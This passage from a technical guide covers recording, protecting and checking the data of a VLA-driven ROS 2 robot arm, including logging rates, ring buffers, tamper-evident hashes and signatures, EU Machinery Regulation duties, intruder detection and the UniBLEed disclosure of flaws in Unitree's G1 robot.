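or 224 kB/s, about 0.8 GB an hour. Temperature changes slowly enough to log once a second, but keeping it at the full rate costs only 0.1 GB an hour.

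The intended positions add very little to the log. A chunk of 25 targets for seven joints and a gripper takes 800 bytes, so two chunks a second come to about 6 MB an hour. Two 8-byte time stamps for every control cycle add 58 MB an hour.

The cameras produce far more. Three cameras with 640 by 480 pixels, 3 bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second make

$$3 \times 640 \times 480 \times 3 \times 30 = 82{,}944{,}000\ \text{bytes/s}$$

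or 83 MB/s, about 299 GB an hour and some 370 times the joint data. One eight-hour shift of raw video takes 2.4 TB. The joint data from 250 such shifts, roughly a working year, take 1.6 TB.

Real systems show a similar imbalance. *Boxi* records about 25 GB in 10 minutes, nearly all of it from cameras and laser scanners, with little more than 0.1 GB from motion sensors and status data. Liu and colleagues cite rates from 800 bytes per second for motion data alone to 246 MB per second for a robot with many sensors.

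The builder can therefore keep every motor signal in full but has to select images. The obvious ones to keep are the frames that the policy used. Saving one frame from each camera for every chunk takes about 20 GB an hour at full size, or 3.7 GB an hour if the frames are shrunk to the 240 by 240 pixels that *I3L* records. If the VLA works from images of that size, the smaller frames are also the exact input it received.

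Those frames are half a second apart, and the hand can travel 50 cm in between, so they may miss a collision. To capture collisions, the robot needs full-rate video from the seconds around an alarm. It can hold this video in a temporary buffer and save it only when the monitor raises an alarm. Compression would allow more continuous video, but lossy formats such as JPEG change pixel values, and a policy replayed on the changed images may not produce the original chunk. *Knocked Off Course* stores its frames without loss in all but one of its collections.

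### The ethical black box

Aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern recorders log more than 1,000 parameters. Robots have no equivalent in general use. In 2021 an international group proposed a black box for every autonomous system, according to Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021). The group expected insurers, courts and customers to create pressure to adopt the recorders, and did not ask governments to require them.

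*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) gives a more detailed proposal, a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. The ethical black box is a device or program that records a robot's sensor readings, actuator data and decisions. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect the robot's operation. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues call the box "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy such a robot without one.

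The draft defines three types of record:

- A single meta data record identifies the robot, its manufacturer, the person responsible for it and the recorder itself.
- A single "data data" record counts the stored records and gives the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
- Many robot data records hold the robot's operation. When storage is full, new ones overwrite the oldest.

Robot data records have fields for the demanded and actual value of each actuator, which correspond to two links of the command chain. Other fields hold camera images, text commands, and a decision code with a reason. The times on the robot's clock and the recorder's clock are both required, so an investigator can see whether they disagreed. But the actuator, sensor and decision fields are all optional, so a recorder could comply without logging any movement.

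The suggested rates suit slow social robots better than a fast arm. By default, the recorder logs actuators every 2 s, images every 10 s and user commands as they occur. The example robot's hand could travel 2 m between two actuator records. The text format would also be wasteful at 1,000 Hz, because the demanded and actual values for seven joints take 224 characters, as many bytes as all eight values for those joints take in binary. The format has no dedicated fields for action chunks, random seeds or model files, although manufacturers may define their own.

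Parts of the draft are still rough. It calls for a 64-bit checksum, which takes 16 hexadecimal characters, but allots only 8. Even at full length, the checksum would detect only accidental damage, because someone who altered a record could recompute it.

The standard appears to have stopped at this first version. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield called the draft incomplete, asked for comments and promised further versions. The project's list of *publications and useful links*, which runs to 2025, contains no further versions, though it does include later work on accident investigation, such as the exoskeleton study. A builder can borrow the draft's structure, especially the two clocks and the paired actuator values, but will have to choose the rates and most of the fields.

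More recently, Liu and colleagues have been helping to write ISO/WD 26264-1, a standard for humanoid robot datasets that is still a working draft. It is meant to make data reusable across robots and tasks, not to support accident investigation, but it addresses clocks, calibration and units, which matter for both purposes.

### The legal minimum in Europe

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Its Annex III gives manufacturers who sell machines in the EU three duties that affect a robot's logs.

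| Part of Annex III | What the machine must record | For how long | Which machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.9 | Evidence of any intervention in the software, legitimate or not, and of changes to the software or its configuration | Not stated | All |
| 1.2.1(f) | A tracing log of data about interventions, and of safety-software versions uploaded after sale or first use | Five years after the upload | All |
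| 1.2.1, rules for self-evolving machines | Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection | Those with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour, designed for varying levels of autonomy |

Section 1.1.9 also requires the machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to provide that information at any time. The duty to collect evidence also covers hardware that gives access to critical software.

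These duties cover far less than a monitor needs. They don't mention joint positions, motor currents, camera images or action chunks, and they set no sampling rate, file format or clock accuracy. Annex III also doesn't state whether the manufacturer or the owner keeps the logs. The five-year period starts with a software upload, so it is unclear when it starts for an intervention that involves no upload. Under both retention rules, the records serve "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Whether an owner may also use them to investigate an accident is open to interpretation.

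The one-year rule may not apply to the policy. On the example robot, the VLA decides how to pick up a cup, which is not a safety function, so a manufacturer could argue that the rule doesn't cover the VLA's chunks. There is a stronger case for covering a learned detector that stops the arm when a person approaches. Even then, the regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving behaviour", and it is debatable whether a network that stops learning before sale qualifies.

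The regulation excludes machines, including robots, that are designed for temporary research use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances that come under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, so the maker of a home robot has to establish first which rules apply.

A draft European standard, prEN 50742, would fill some of these gaps. According to CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), consultation on the draft closed in February 2026, and the standard is not yet published. It covers what evidence to collect, how to log and protect it, and how long to store it. It defines an intervention as an action or event that changes software or data and so modifies or interrupts the machine's behaviour. Updating safety software would count, but opening a safety gate would not. Evidence can include a broken seal or scratch marks as well as log entries. A false trajectory published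 on the robot's network is harder to classify because it changes the arm's movement without changing any stored software, and a manufacturer might not log it.

The EU amended the regulation in July 2026. The amending act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes Articles 8, 20 and 47 but not the three recording duties or the main application date. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the amendment also gives that date as 20 January 2027.

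The amendment requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI systems in machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect parts of the EU's AI Act, including Article 19 on automatically generated logs. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until the new requirements apply, a manufacturer can meet the recording duties by logging only software changes and safety decisions, which may not explain why a robot arm moved.

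## Recording without disturbing control, and protecting the record

Poorly designed logging can disrupt the control loop it monitors, and a log that an intruder can edit is weak evidence. Logging code has to fit within the joint controller's 1 ms cycle even when the disk or network is slow.

### How logging makes a control loop late

Suppose the control thread, the sequence of instructions that runs the loop, needs 0.3 ms of each cycle, leaving 0.7 ms to spare. The simplest way to log is to add a line of code to that thread that writes the joint data to a file. Usually the operating system copies the data into memory and the thread continues within microseconds, but sometimes the thread has to wait for the storage device.

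The forum post *SD card logging performance on Cube Orange* gives an idea of how long that wait can be. A user tested the memory card in a drone's flight controller, and the slowest write took 27 to 36 ms in each of three runs and 1,011 ms in the next. A 1 kHz control loop that waited for these writes would miss about 30 cycles in the first three runs and about 1,000 in the last. Franka's arm, which stops after 20 lost packets in a row, would stop in both cases.

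Allocating memory during a control cycle can also cause delay, because the program may have to wait for the operating system to find memory or for another thread to finish its own request. *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (2022) cites an evaluation in which allocating memory for incoming messages took a significant part of ROS 2's processing time.

Locks can delay even the most urgent thread. Suppose the control thread and a background thread share a buffer, and a lock lets only one of them use it at a time. While the background thread holds the lock, a vision program with a priority between theirs interrupts it for 20 ms. The control thread has the highest priority but still waits 20 ms, because the background thread cannot run and release the lock.

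Passing large messages between programs also uses a lot of processor time. In *Impact of ROS 2 Node Composition in Robotic Systems* (2023), throughput between separate programs peaked at messages slightly under 65 KB, the largest packet the network protocol allows, and the transfer kept more than two processor cores busy. The software has to split larger messages, so each of the example robot's 921,600-byte camera frames needs at least 15 packets.

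### A ring buffer and a second thread

The standard way to record without disturbing control is to keep slow work out of the control thread. It uses a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory whose slots a program fills in order, returning to the first slot after filling the last.

1. Before the loop starts, the program allocates the buffer, locks it into physical memory and writes to every part of it, so the operating system has nothing left to do for it later.
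2. In each cycle, the control thread copies one fixed-size record into the next free slot. On the example robot, the record holds 224 bytes of joint data, two 8-byte time stamps and an 8-byte sequence number, padded to 256 bytes.
3. The control thread advances a write counter. Because it does this only after finishing the copy, no other thread reads a half-written record.
4. A writer thread with a lower priority, running on another processor core, wakes every 10 ms or so and writes all the new records to the file in one batch.
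5. The writer thread advances a read counter, which frees the slots.

Only one thread changes each counter, so the design needs no lock. Copying 256 bytes takes well under a microsecond, less than a thousandth of the cycle.

PX4, open-source autopilot software for drones, works in much the same way. According to its *Modules Reference*, a main thread collects new data and passes it through a buffer to a writer thread, which writes the file. The control thread still depends on the operating system to run it on time. Casini and colleagues summarise tests in which ROS 2's message delays grew on a heavily loaded standard Linux system but stayed bounded with PREEMPT_RT, a set of changes that makes Linux respond more predictably.

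The buffer has to hold everything that arrives during the longest pause in writing. With *f* records a second and a pause of *t*<sub>pause</sub>, the number of slots *N* must satisfy

$$N \ge f\,t_{\text{pause}}$$

At 1,000 records a second, a buffer needs 1,011 slots, or 259 kB, to cover a pause of 1.011 s. A buffer for ten seconds takes only 2.56 MB, so there is little reason to use a smaller one.

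The storage device must also be fast enough to clear the backlog after a pause. In its good runs, the user's card wrote about 346 KB/s, while the example robot's joint records arrive at 256 kB/s. Clearing the backlog from the long pause would take about 3 s. The user then bought a SanDisk Extreme U3, a model that PX4's *Logging* lists as reliable and rates at 1,500 KB/s or more. It wrote only 109 KB/s in its first run. At that speed the joint data would eventually overflow any buffer, so builders should test the card they intend to use in the computer that will use it.

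### When the buffer fills

If the buffer fills anyway, the control thread must not wait for space. It should discard the new record, add one to a count of discarded records and continue. Overwriting the oldest records would be worse in this design because the writer thread may be reading them.

An unrecorded gap can look like a fault. Suppose a logger records a joint's position every millisecond, and 50 records are missing while the joint turns at 1 radian per second. The joint moves about 0.05 radian during the gap. If an analysis program treats the records on either side as 1 ms apart, it calculates a speed of about 50 radians per second and reports a runaway joint. A gap can also hide a real fault, or result from an intruder deleting records. Sequence numbers show where records are missing, and the logger's count of discarded records shows how many it dropped itself. If more records are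 missing than the logger counted as discarded, something else removed the rest.

Gaps in the log are also most likely during incidents, when the record is needed most. A collision triggers alarms, the alarms trigger extra recording, and that slows the disk.

According to the PX4 drone autopilot project, most of the memory cards it tested pause for several hundred milliseconds several times a minute, and the log loses data if the buffer fills during a pause. PX4 records about 50 KB/s by default, so it needs a 25 KB buffer to cover a 500 ms pause. The format described in PX4's *ULog File Format* records the length of each dropout in milliseconds. It also has markers from which software can resume reading after damaged data, and it lets the autopilot append crash information to a log that ended in the middle of a message.

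While recording, ROS 2's standard recorder, rosbag2, publishes the number of lost messages on a dedicated topic. According to ROS, it does this once a second by default but lists only topics that lost messages. A lack of reported losses could therefore mean that nothing was lost or that the recorder had crashed. A monitor can tell the difference by also checking that the recorder is still running and the file is still growing.

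### What tracing costs

To find out why a cycle ran late, which message recordings do not show, a builder can use tracing. Tracing records the precise times of events inside the software, such as the start and end of each function.

*ros2_tracing* (Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais, 2022) added tracepoints to the core of ROS 2. A tracepoint is an instruction that records an event and its time whenever the program reaches it. To keep these records short, ros2_tracing stores descriptive information, such as a publisher's name and topic, once at start-up, and each later event carries only an identifying number that an analyst can match to the description. LTTng, a low-overhead Linux tool, stores each event in about 158 nanoseconds.

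Bédard and colleagues measured how much tracing delays messages sent from one node to another. They tested four rates, from 100 to 2,000 messages a second, and four sizes, from 1 to 256 KiB. They ran each of the 16 combinations for an hour without tracing and an hour with every tracepoint on, using a PREEMPT_RT kernel and the highest real-time priority. Tracing added 0.0033 ms to the average message delay, and half of the values lay between 0.0010 and 0.0056 ms. The average increase is about twice the 0.00158 ms expected from the 10 tracepoints that each message passes.

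If the example robot's loop handled one message per cycle, the 0.0033 ms delay would take up 0.33% of its time. The delay is also about a sixth of the 20-microsecond average lateness of the ROS 2 demonstration loop in the first section. Rare long delays matter more, so a builder should run the loop for hours both with and without tracing and compare the worst cycles.

The 2026 survey by Casini and colleagues gives no newer measurement of this overhead and describes the existing result as a mean increase in delay of less than 15%. The percentage is highest for small messages, such as joint commands, because they have the shortest delays to begin with. The survey also covers newer tools that do more. One of them, TILDE, can report missed deadlines while the robot works, but it adds traffic by publishing a tracking message alongside each original message.

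In one of Bédard and colleagues' examples, a function that should have run every 100 ms once ran after 107.8 ms. The combined trace of ROS 2 and Linux showed that its thread had spent 9.9 ms waiting for a processor while other programs ran. A recording of messages would have shown only that a message was late. Bédard and colleagues suggest a future use of the same method, which can also reveal memory allocations in a running loop.

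### What ordinary message recording costs

Unless programs share memory, a publisher normally sends each subscriber a separate copy of every message, so recording a topic adds at least the topic's full data rate to network traffic.

In *ros2probe*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of recording on a wired 1-gigabit-per-second link. One laptop sent about 830 megabits per second of simulated vehicle data, and another received it without loss. When the second laptop also recorded every topic with rosbag2, the original subscriber lost 75.5% of its messages. With ROS 2's reliable delivery setting, which resends lost messages, losses were 24.0% without the recorder and 79.3% with it. At lower data rates the recorder caused no loss on the wired link, apart from one heavy stream under reliable delivery.

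The example robot could have the same problem. Its three cameras produce 664 megabits per second, which fits on a gigabit link between the camera computer and the VLA's computer. A recorder on the VLA's computer would request a second copy and raise the total to 1,327 megabits per second, more than the link can carry. The full-rate video recorder should therefore run on the camera computer. The VLA's program can record the few frames the policy used, since it has already received them.

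A recording can also differ from what other programs received. When Yu and colleagues dropped 10% of packets at random, the subscriber lost 9.2% of the messages and rosbag2 lost 11.1%, but only 9% of the messages that the subscriber missed were also missing from the recording. With losses like these, a recording would contain many commands that the joint controller never received, which is another reason for the controller to log what it receives.

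Yu and colleagues' own tool avoids both problems by reading copies of the packets that already pass through the computer's network interface. In the same tests, it caused no message loss and missed exactly the messages that the subscriber missed. It can't record data that programs exchange through shared memory, because that data never reaches the network interface.

Slow storage can limit recording even when the network is fast enough. On a Raspberry Pi, rosbag2's memory use grew when it recorded 262 megabits per second because the memory card could not keep up, and the test could not run at twice that rate. ROS provides a benchmark that measures the percentage of messages that reach the file, using either simulated publishers or the storage software alone. Builders can use it to find the load at which a particular computer starts losing data.

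The file format affects both recording speed and what data survives a power cut. *Comparison of Rosbag2 Storage Plugins* (Smith, 2022) compared SQLite, a general-purpose database that was then rosbag2's default, with MCAP, a format for recording streams of messages. The test wrote 250 MiB to memory as fast as possible, so disk speed did not affect the results. MCAP matched or clearly beat SQLite when both used default settings. SQLite's defaults put the whole file at risk if the power failed, and its safer setting was slower. The comparison appeared on MCAP's own website, and current speeds may differ because it is four years old.

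MCAP can add a checksum to each block of data to detect damage, but in Smith's test this slowed writing considerably. A faster preset omits the checksums and the index used to find messages by topic. ROS recommends this preset for robots with little computing power and advises processing the files afterwards. For a log that may become evidence, the checksums are worth keeping if the computer has enough processing power.

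### Rate, compression and triggers

A builder who cannot store everything has three main ways to store less.

| Choice on the example robot | Saving | What the log loses |
|---|---|---|
| Record joint data at 100 Hz, not 1,000 Hz | 0.7 GB an hour | Events shorter than 10 ms |
| Store images as JPEG, not raw | Often about nine-tenths of the volume | The exact pixels the policy received |
| Save full-rate video only around alarms | Nearly all of 299 GB an hour | Video of anything that raises no alarm |

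Logging joint signals at a lower rate saves little and can hide a collision. In the earlier example of fingers trapped against the shelf, the monitor had 10 ms to detect contact, and a 100 Hz log would hold only one sample from that time. If the data must pass over a slow radio link, the robot can send the lowest and highest value of each signal in every 10 ms. This takes a fifth of the space and preserves the peaks but not their shape.

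Compressing a recording can delay closing the file. *Learning in Orbit* (2026), a spacecraft experiment, found that rosbag2 took about 10 minutes to compress a 5 GB recording to 4 GB before it could close the file. Without compression, the file closed almost at once. The experiment recorded uncompressed data and compressed them later, before sending them to Earth. A robot that may lose power at any moment has an even stronger reason to do the same. It can also start a new file every minute, so that a crash endangers only the newest one. A recent version of rosbag2 can keep a fixed number of these files and replace the oldest, according to ROS.

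### Keeping the 30 seconds before an alarm

Triggered recording works like a car's dashboard camera, holding video in a buffer and saving it only when an alarm sounds. When this buffer is full, new data should overwrite the oldest, unlike in the buffer that feeds the continuous log.

For the example robot, 30 s of history needs

$$30 \times 82.9\ \text{MB} \approx 2.5\ \text{GB}$$

for raw video and 30 × 224 kB, or 6.7 MB, for joint data. Only the video needs the trigger, since the robot records its joint data continuously.

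Combining continuous and on-request recording in rosbag2 takes two recorders, because snapshot mode writes nothing to disk until it receives a request. One recorder continuously stores the joint data, commands, action chunks and policy frames. The other runs in snapshot mode, subscribes only to the cameras and keeps the last 30 s in memory. According to the ROS documentation, memory use can reach twice the limit the user sets, so the computer needs about 5 GB of free memory.

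A snapshot contains only what is in the buffer when the request arrives. The monitor can capture what happened after the alarm by sending the request 10 s late, which yields 20 s of video from before the alarm and 10 s from after it. Saving the video takes 5 s on a disk that writes 500 MB/s. If both logs share the disk, the joint log's 10 s buffer covers that delay, but separate disks are safer.

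Because the buffer is in memory, a power cut destroys it. An emergency stop that switches off the whole robot would erase the video of the accident. The recorder needs a power supply that stays on after an emergency stop, or a battery that lasts until the video is saved.

False alarms use storage too. If the monitor raises one every 10 minutes, an eight-hour shift produces 48 clips, or 120 GB. Deleting routine clips after a few days is a better way to save space than making the trigger less sensitive, because a missed trigger loses evidence for good.

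Slow faults are the main weakness of this design. If the shoulder encoder drifts by 0.125 radian over ten eight-hour shifts, its error grows by only 0.000013 radian in any 30 s, which shifts the hand by 0.01 mm. Nothing in the buffer looks unusual, and no alarm sounds until the hand misses the cup. The saved video shows a hand 10 cm off target, but not whether the error began that morning or two weeks earlier.

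The continuous log fills part of this gap. The policy's camera frames show where the arm actually was, and an investigator can compare them with each day's encoder readings. The robot should also save some full-rate clips at random times, perhaps one an hour, which would take 20 GB a shift. These clips capture slow changes without depending on the monitor, and they include normal behaviour for comparison, which a collection of only alarms would lack.

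### Protecting the record from an intruder

Anyone who controls the main computer can alter or delete a log kept on it. The next section describes a documented takeover of a main computer. An intruder may want to delete the commands that moved the arm, change them so that the movement looks like a fault, or add false ones. Four protections can limit this tampering, and they differ in what they guarantee for records made before and after a takeover.

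Chained hashes make changes visible. The logger groups the records into blocks, perhaps one per second, and computes a hash of each block together with the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the new block, *H* is the hash function and the double bar means joining the two pieces of data. Changing one block changes its hash and every later one. But the calculation uses no secret, so an intruder can change a block and recompute all the hashes after it. The chain protects old records only if a copy of a recent hash is stored where the intruder can't reach it.

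A digital signature adds a secret to the log: only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the key is in a file on the main computer, the intruder can read it and sign a forged history. A security chip can hold the key and sign data without revealing it. The intruder can still ask the chip to sign false records, so each signature should include a counter that the chip can only increase. If the counter stands at 41,210 but the log's last signature carries 41,150, then 60 signatures are missing, and an investigator knows that someone has cut the end off the log. Forged replacements for old records would carry counter values that are too high.

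Such a chip can take 100 ms or more to sign, a hundred control cycles, so the writer thread should do the signing. If the logger signs once a second, an intruder can alter undetected at most the unsigned records from about the last second before the takeover.

Write-once storage prevents changes to data already written. The storage device itself must enforce this, because an intruder with full control of the main computer can remove restrictions that its operating system imposes. Off-board storage gives the same protection if the robot's account on the receiving server can add records but not change or delete them. PX4 can send its log over a radio link during flight, using a protocol that tolerates lost data, although this feature is meant for convenience, not security.

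The example robot's joint records need about 2 megabits per second, which an ordinary wireless network can carry, but raw video needs 664 megabits per second. The robot can instead keep the frames on board and send a 32-byte hash of each one, which takes 2.9 kB/s for three cameras. An investigator can later check that each surviving frame matches its hash.

Neither kind of storage prevents an intruder from sending false records, cutting the connection or flooding the log. Flooding is especially harmful if the logger frees space automatically by deleting the oldest logs first, as PX4 does. If the example robot's logger did the same, an intruder could erase evidence by generating enough data. A write-once disk would instead fill up and stop recording. The server should limit how much data it accepts from each robot and raise an alarm when records stop arriving.

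Only a separate recorder can keep producing true records after an attacker takes over the main computer. The recorder is a small computer with its own storage and clock, wired to the motor electronics so that it receives the commands and encoder readings directly. As in the ethical black box, data should flow only toward the recorder, so that the main computer cannot change the recorder. The recorder would store an injected command as the motors received it, even if the main computer's log showed something different.

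| Protection | Records from before the takeover | Records from after it |
|---|---|---|
| Chained hashes, all on the main computer | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Chained hashes, with recent ones copied elsewhere | Changes show, up to the last copied hash | No guarantee |
| Signatures from a chip with a counter | Changes and deletions show, up to the last signature | The chip signs whatever it receives |
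| Write-once or off-board storage | The records survive | Records may be false or missing |
| Separate recorder wired to the motors | The records survive | Commands and joint readings stay genuine, but data from the main computer may be false |

Even a separate recorder can't detect a false encoder reading unless it can observe the arm independently. It also requires a second computer, which may not be worth adding to a robot that works away from people. Hashes, signatures and off-board copies need little extra hardware, and most robots with a network connection can use them.

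The EU's recording duties also make protecting the record a legal question, because evidence of an intervention is weak if the person who intervened can edit it.

### Recordings of homes and workers

The example robot's cameras record the room and whoever is in it. In a home, the footage shows children, visitors and what is lying on the table, and in a factory it shows how fast each person works. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that control such recordings to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary.

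Saving data selectively does the most to protect people's privacy. With triggered recording, the robot discards most of its video within 30 s. However, the clips it keeps probably show people more often than the discarded video did, because many alarms sound when someone comes close. The smaller frames that the policy uses reveal less than full-size ones. Blurring faces before saving would protect people further but, like JPEG compression, could stop a replay from reproducing the policy's decision. The builder can instead blur the copies that most staff see and restrict access to the originals. Even joint data reveal when someone was at home using the robot.

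Encryption protects the data if someone steals the disk. PX4's *Log Encryption* describes a suitable method, in which the drone encrypts each log with a new key, encrypts that key with a public key, and stores the encrypted key in the same file. Only the matching private key, which the owner keeps elsewhere, can unlock the log. The feature is off by default, and users have to build the software themselves with their own public key.

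An intruder who controls the computer can still read the images before they are encrypted. Encryption also doesn't prove who wrote a log, because anyone with the public key can encrypt a forged one, so logs still need signatures.

Encrypting the files does not protect images while they travel over the robot's network. Yu and colleagues' tool works because ROS 2's usual communication software sends message contents unencrypted. An intruder on the same network could read the camera images in the same way, without appearing in the list of subscribers. The builder should turn on ROS 2's optional encryption or keep the camera traffic on a network that outsiders can't join.

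Encrypted recordings also need rules about who may view them. Engineers investigating alarms need some of the video, but a supervisor judging a worker's speed does not. The private key should be on a separate machine that decrypts one clip at a time and records who asked for it and why. PX4's instructions also allow users to put the private key on a private log-analysis server, which is convenient but lets anyone who breaks into that server read every log.

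If the tamper-evident hash chain contains only the hash of each clip, the owner can delete a clip without breaking the chain. The chain still shows that the clip existed but doesn't reveal its contents. On write-once storage, where clips can't be deleted, the owner can encrypt each clip with a separate key and destroy that key to make the clip unreadable. The keys must be kept on storage that allows deletion.

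Images and legally required records should go into separate files. A video clip might be due for deletion after a month, while the log of software changes has to be kept for years. An automatic rule that deletes the oldest files first could remove legally required records to make room for more video.

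## Checking commands before they reach the motors

Checking each command before it reaches the motors can prevent a movement that a log would only let people investigate afterwards. The check tests whether the right program sent the command and whether the robot may carry it out now. A command can pass one test and fail the other, as when an intruder sends a gentle, ordinary-looking movement or the genuine VLA commands a movement that would drive the hand into the table.

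### What normal traffic looks like

ROS 2 does not authenticate senders by default (*Privadome*, 2022), so any program can publish on a topic unless the builder adds protection. In an experiment reported in *Towards a Privacy-preserving Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection in Data Distribution Services* (2021), messages from extra publishers reached the existing subscriber on the type of messaging software that ROS 2 uses.

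A second publisher on the chunk topic therefore breaks no rule of ROS 2. A monitor can recognise it as an anomaly only by comparing the traffic with a baseline, a record of how the robot communicates when it works properly. For the example robot, part of the baseline might look like this:

| Topic | Only expected publisher | Messages per second |
|---|---|---|
| Images, one topic per camera | That camera's node | 30 |
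| Joint readings | Joint controller | 1,000 |
| Action chunks | VLA node | 2 |
| Joint targets | Trajectory controller | 1,000 |
| Wheel speeds | Navigation node | 20 while driving, otherwise 0 |

Start-up, normal work and maintenance each need their own baseline. Otherwise every engineer who plugs in a laptop sets off an alarm.

The packet-reading tool from Yu and colleagues can collect most of this information without sending anything, by reading the discovery messages that ROS 2 programs use to announce their topics to one another. The standard command-line tools rely on a background program that takes part in discovery itself, which adds traffic. In a test with one robot program, the background program raised the number of discovery messages from 52 to 134.

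Discovery also gives the monitor an early warning, because a subscriber receives data only from publishers it has already matched through discovery. A new publisher's announcement therefore comes before its first false chunk. These announcements stay visible on the network even when programs on the same computer exchange data through shared memory.

### Signs of an intruder

The clearest sign is a second publisher on a command topic. The monitor should identify publishers by the 16-byte identifier that accompanies their messages rather than by node name, because programs choose their own node names and an intruder can reuse the VLA's. The identifier usually changes when a program restarts, so a new one is suspicious unless it follows a logged restart.

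A doubled message rate is another sign. If the VLA and an intruder each publish a chunk every half second, the topic carries four messages a second. Counting messages for a whole second would take too long, but the monitor can check the interval between them and hold back a chunk that arrives too early, such as 0.2 s after the last one. At 1,000 Hz, counting is fast enough, because a 10 ms window that should contain 10 joint targets contains 20. If an intruder first stops the VLA and then publishes at the VLA's usual rate, the message rate stays the same, and the monitor can detect the change only from the identifier.

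Each publisher numbers its messages. A gap in the numbers means that messages were lost, and a repeated number can mean that someone is replaying an old message. Numbers can also repeat for harmless reasons, because reliable delivery resends lost messages and a monitor that listens on several network interfaces can capture one message twice. Yu and colleagues' tool removes such duplicates by comparing the publisher's identifier and the message number.

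An attacker can also replay an old chunk through a new publisher, which gives it a new network number. Each chunk should therefore include its own counter and the capture time of the image it was computed from. Inference on the example robot takes 100 ms, so the controller should reject any chunk whose image is more than, say, 200 ms old on arrival.

Floods of messages are easier to detect on a robot than on an office network because a robot's traffic is more regular. *Securing Swarms* (2025) cites a simulation in which a neural network trained on labelled attacks recognised floods on ROS 2 topics with 97% accuracy, while the one method that learned without labels reached 64%. A fixed maximum rate for each topic needs no training, but it would not catch an attacker who sends a single well-timed chunk.

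On the computer, the monitor checks the running processes and the hashes of program, model and configuration files against an approved list. The list should include configuration files because raising a speed limit can do as much harm as altering a program. Even if every hash matches, an intruder may have altered the copy of a file in memory or the software that computes the hashes.

### Message authentication in ROS 2

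*Robot Operating System 2* (2022) describes three security functions that users can turn on. Authentication uses digital signatures to prove the identity of each participant. Access control limits participants to approved activities, and encryption prevents outsiders from reading messages or replaying them into the network.

On the example robot, the permissions would allow the VLA's program only to read images and joint readings and to publish chunks. An intruder's laptop without a valid certificate could not publish anything. A compromised VLA could still send harmful chunks, but it could not bypass the trajectory controller by publishing joint targets.

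Permissions apply to a whole program, and one program can contain several nodes. If the VLA and the trajectory controller run in the same program for speed, they share an identity and therefore have the same permissions.

The scheme also has weaknesses. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes design flaws that Deng and colleagues found in 2022, which let participants keep access after they should have lost it. The ROS 2 developers have since added a way to revoke certificates. The survey also describes the processing time that security adds as a concern on control topics that run at 100 to 1,000 Hz, especially with reliable delivery. At 1,000 Hz, a delay of 0.1 ms per message would use a tenth of each cycle, so builders should measure the delay on their own hardware.

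Encryption makes passive monitoring harder because a tool that reads packets can no longer interpret them. The standard behind ROS 2's security allows signing without encryption, so a builder could only sign the command topics, leaving them readable to the monitor, and encrypt the camera images, which are private.

As with signed logs, signatures on commands give no protection against an intruder who controls the main computer and can use the VLA's key.

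### The UniBLEed disclosure

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, an account of two flaws in Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot. Either flaw could give an attacker root access (unrestricted control) to the computer that runs the robot's movement. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, the first flaw let someone on the same network run commands without logging in. The second was a lack of authentication in the robot's Bluetooth connection. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a nearby attacker could exploit it without pairing with the robot or obtaining a password. Both entries rate the flaws as high severity and list firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable.

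Unitree fixed part of the problem before the disclosure. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), its cloud service began checking in July that an account owns a robot. This blocks the Bluetooth attack as Laflamme demonstrated it, but doesn't stop someone who already has the robot's key. As of 28 August, no fixed firmware version had been confirmed. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reported in December that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it. Owners should install it but keep watching for signs of intrusion.

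The published descriptions suggest what those signs would be.

| Signal | Where to observe it | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown device connects by Bluetooth | A separate Bluetooth receiver | Someone is setting up the robot |
| The robot joins an unfamiliar Wi-Fi network | The usual access point, which loses the robot | A technician changed the network |
| Control messages come from a device outside the baseline | Another computer on the robot's network | A new remote control |
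| A background service restarts unexpectedly | The robot's system log | A crash or an update |
| A new program file or an unknown process with root access appears | The robot's operating system | An update |
| Someone changes a model file or a collision setting | File hashes | Maintenance |

Any one of these signals can have a harmless cause, but an unknown Bluetooth connection followed within a minute by a service restart and a new root process is hard to explain as maintenance unless the maintenance log records it.

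An intruder with root access can switch off the checks that run on the robot. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could disable collision detection, tamper with the movement logic and replace the onboard AI models. The robot should therefore send its host signals, like its log, to another computer as they occur.

Laflamme also found that one compromised G1 could attack another within Bluetooth range, although he tested this on only two robots in one room. When several robots work together, an alarm on one is a reason to check the others.

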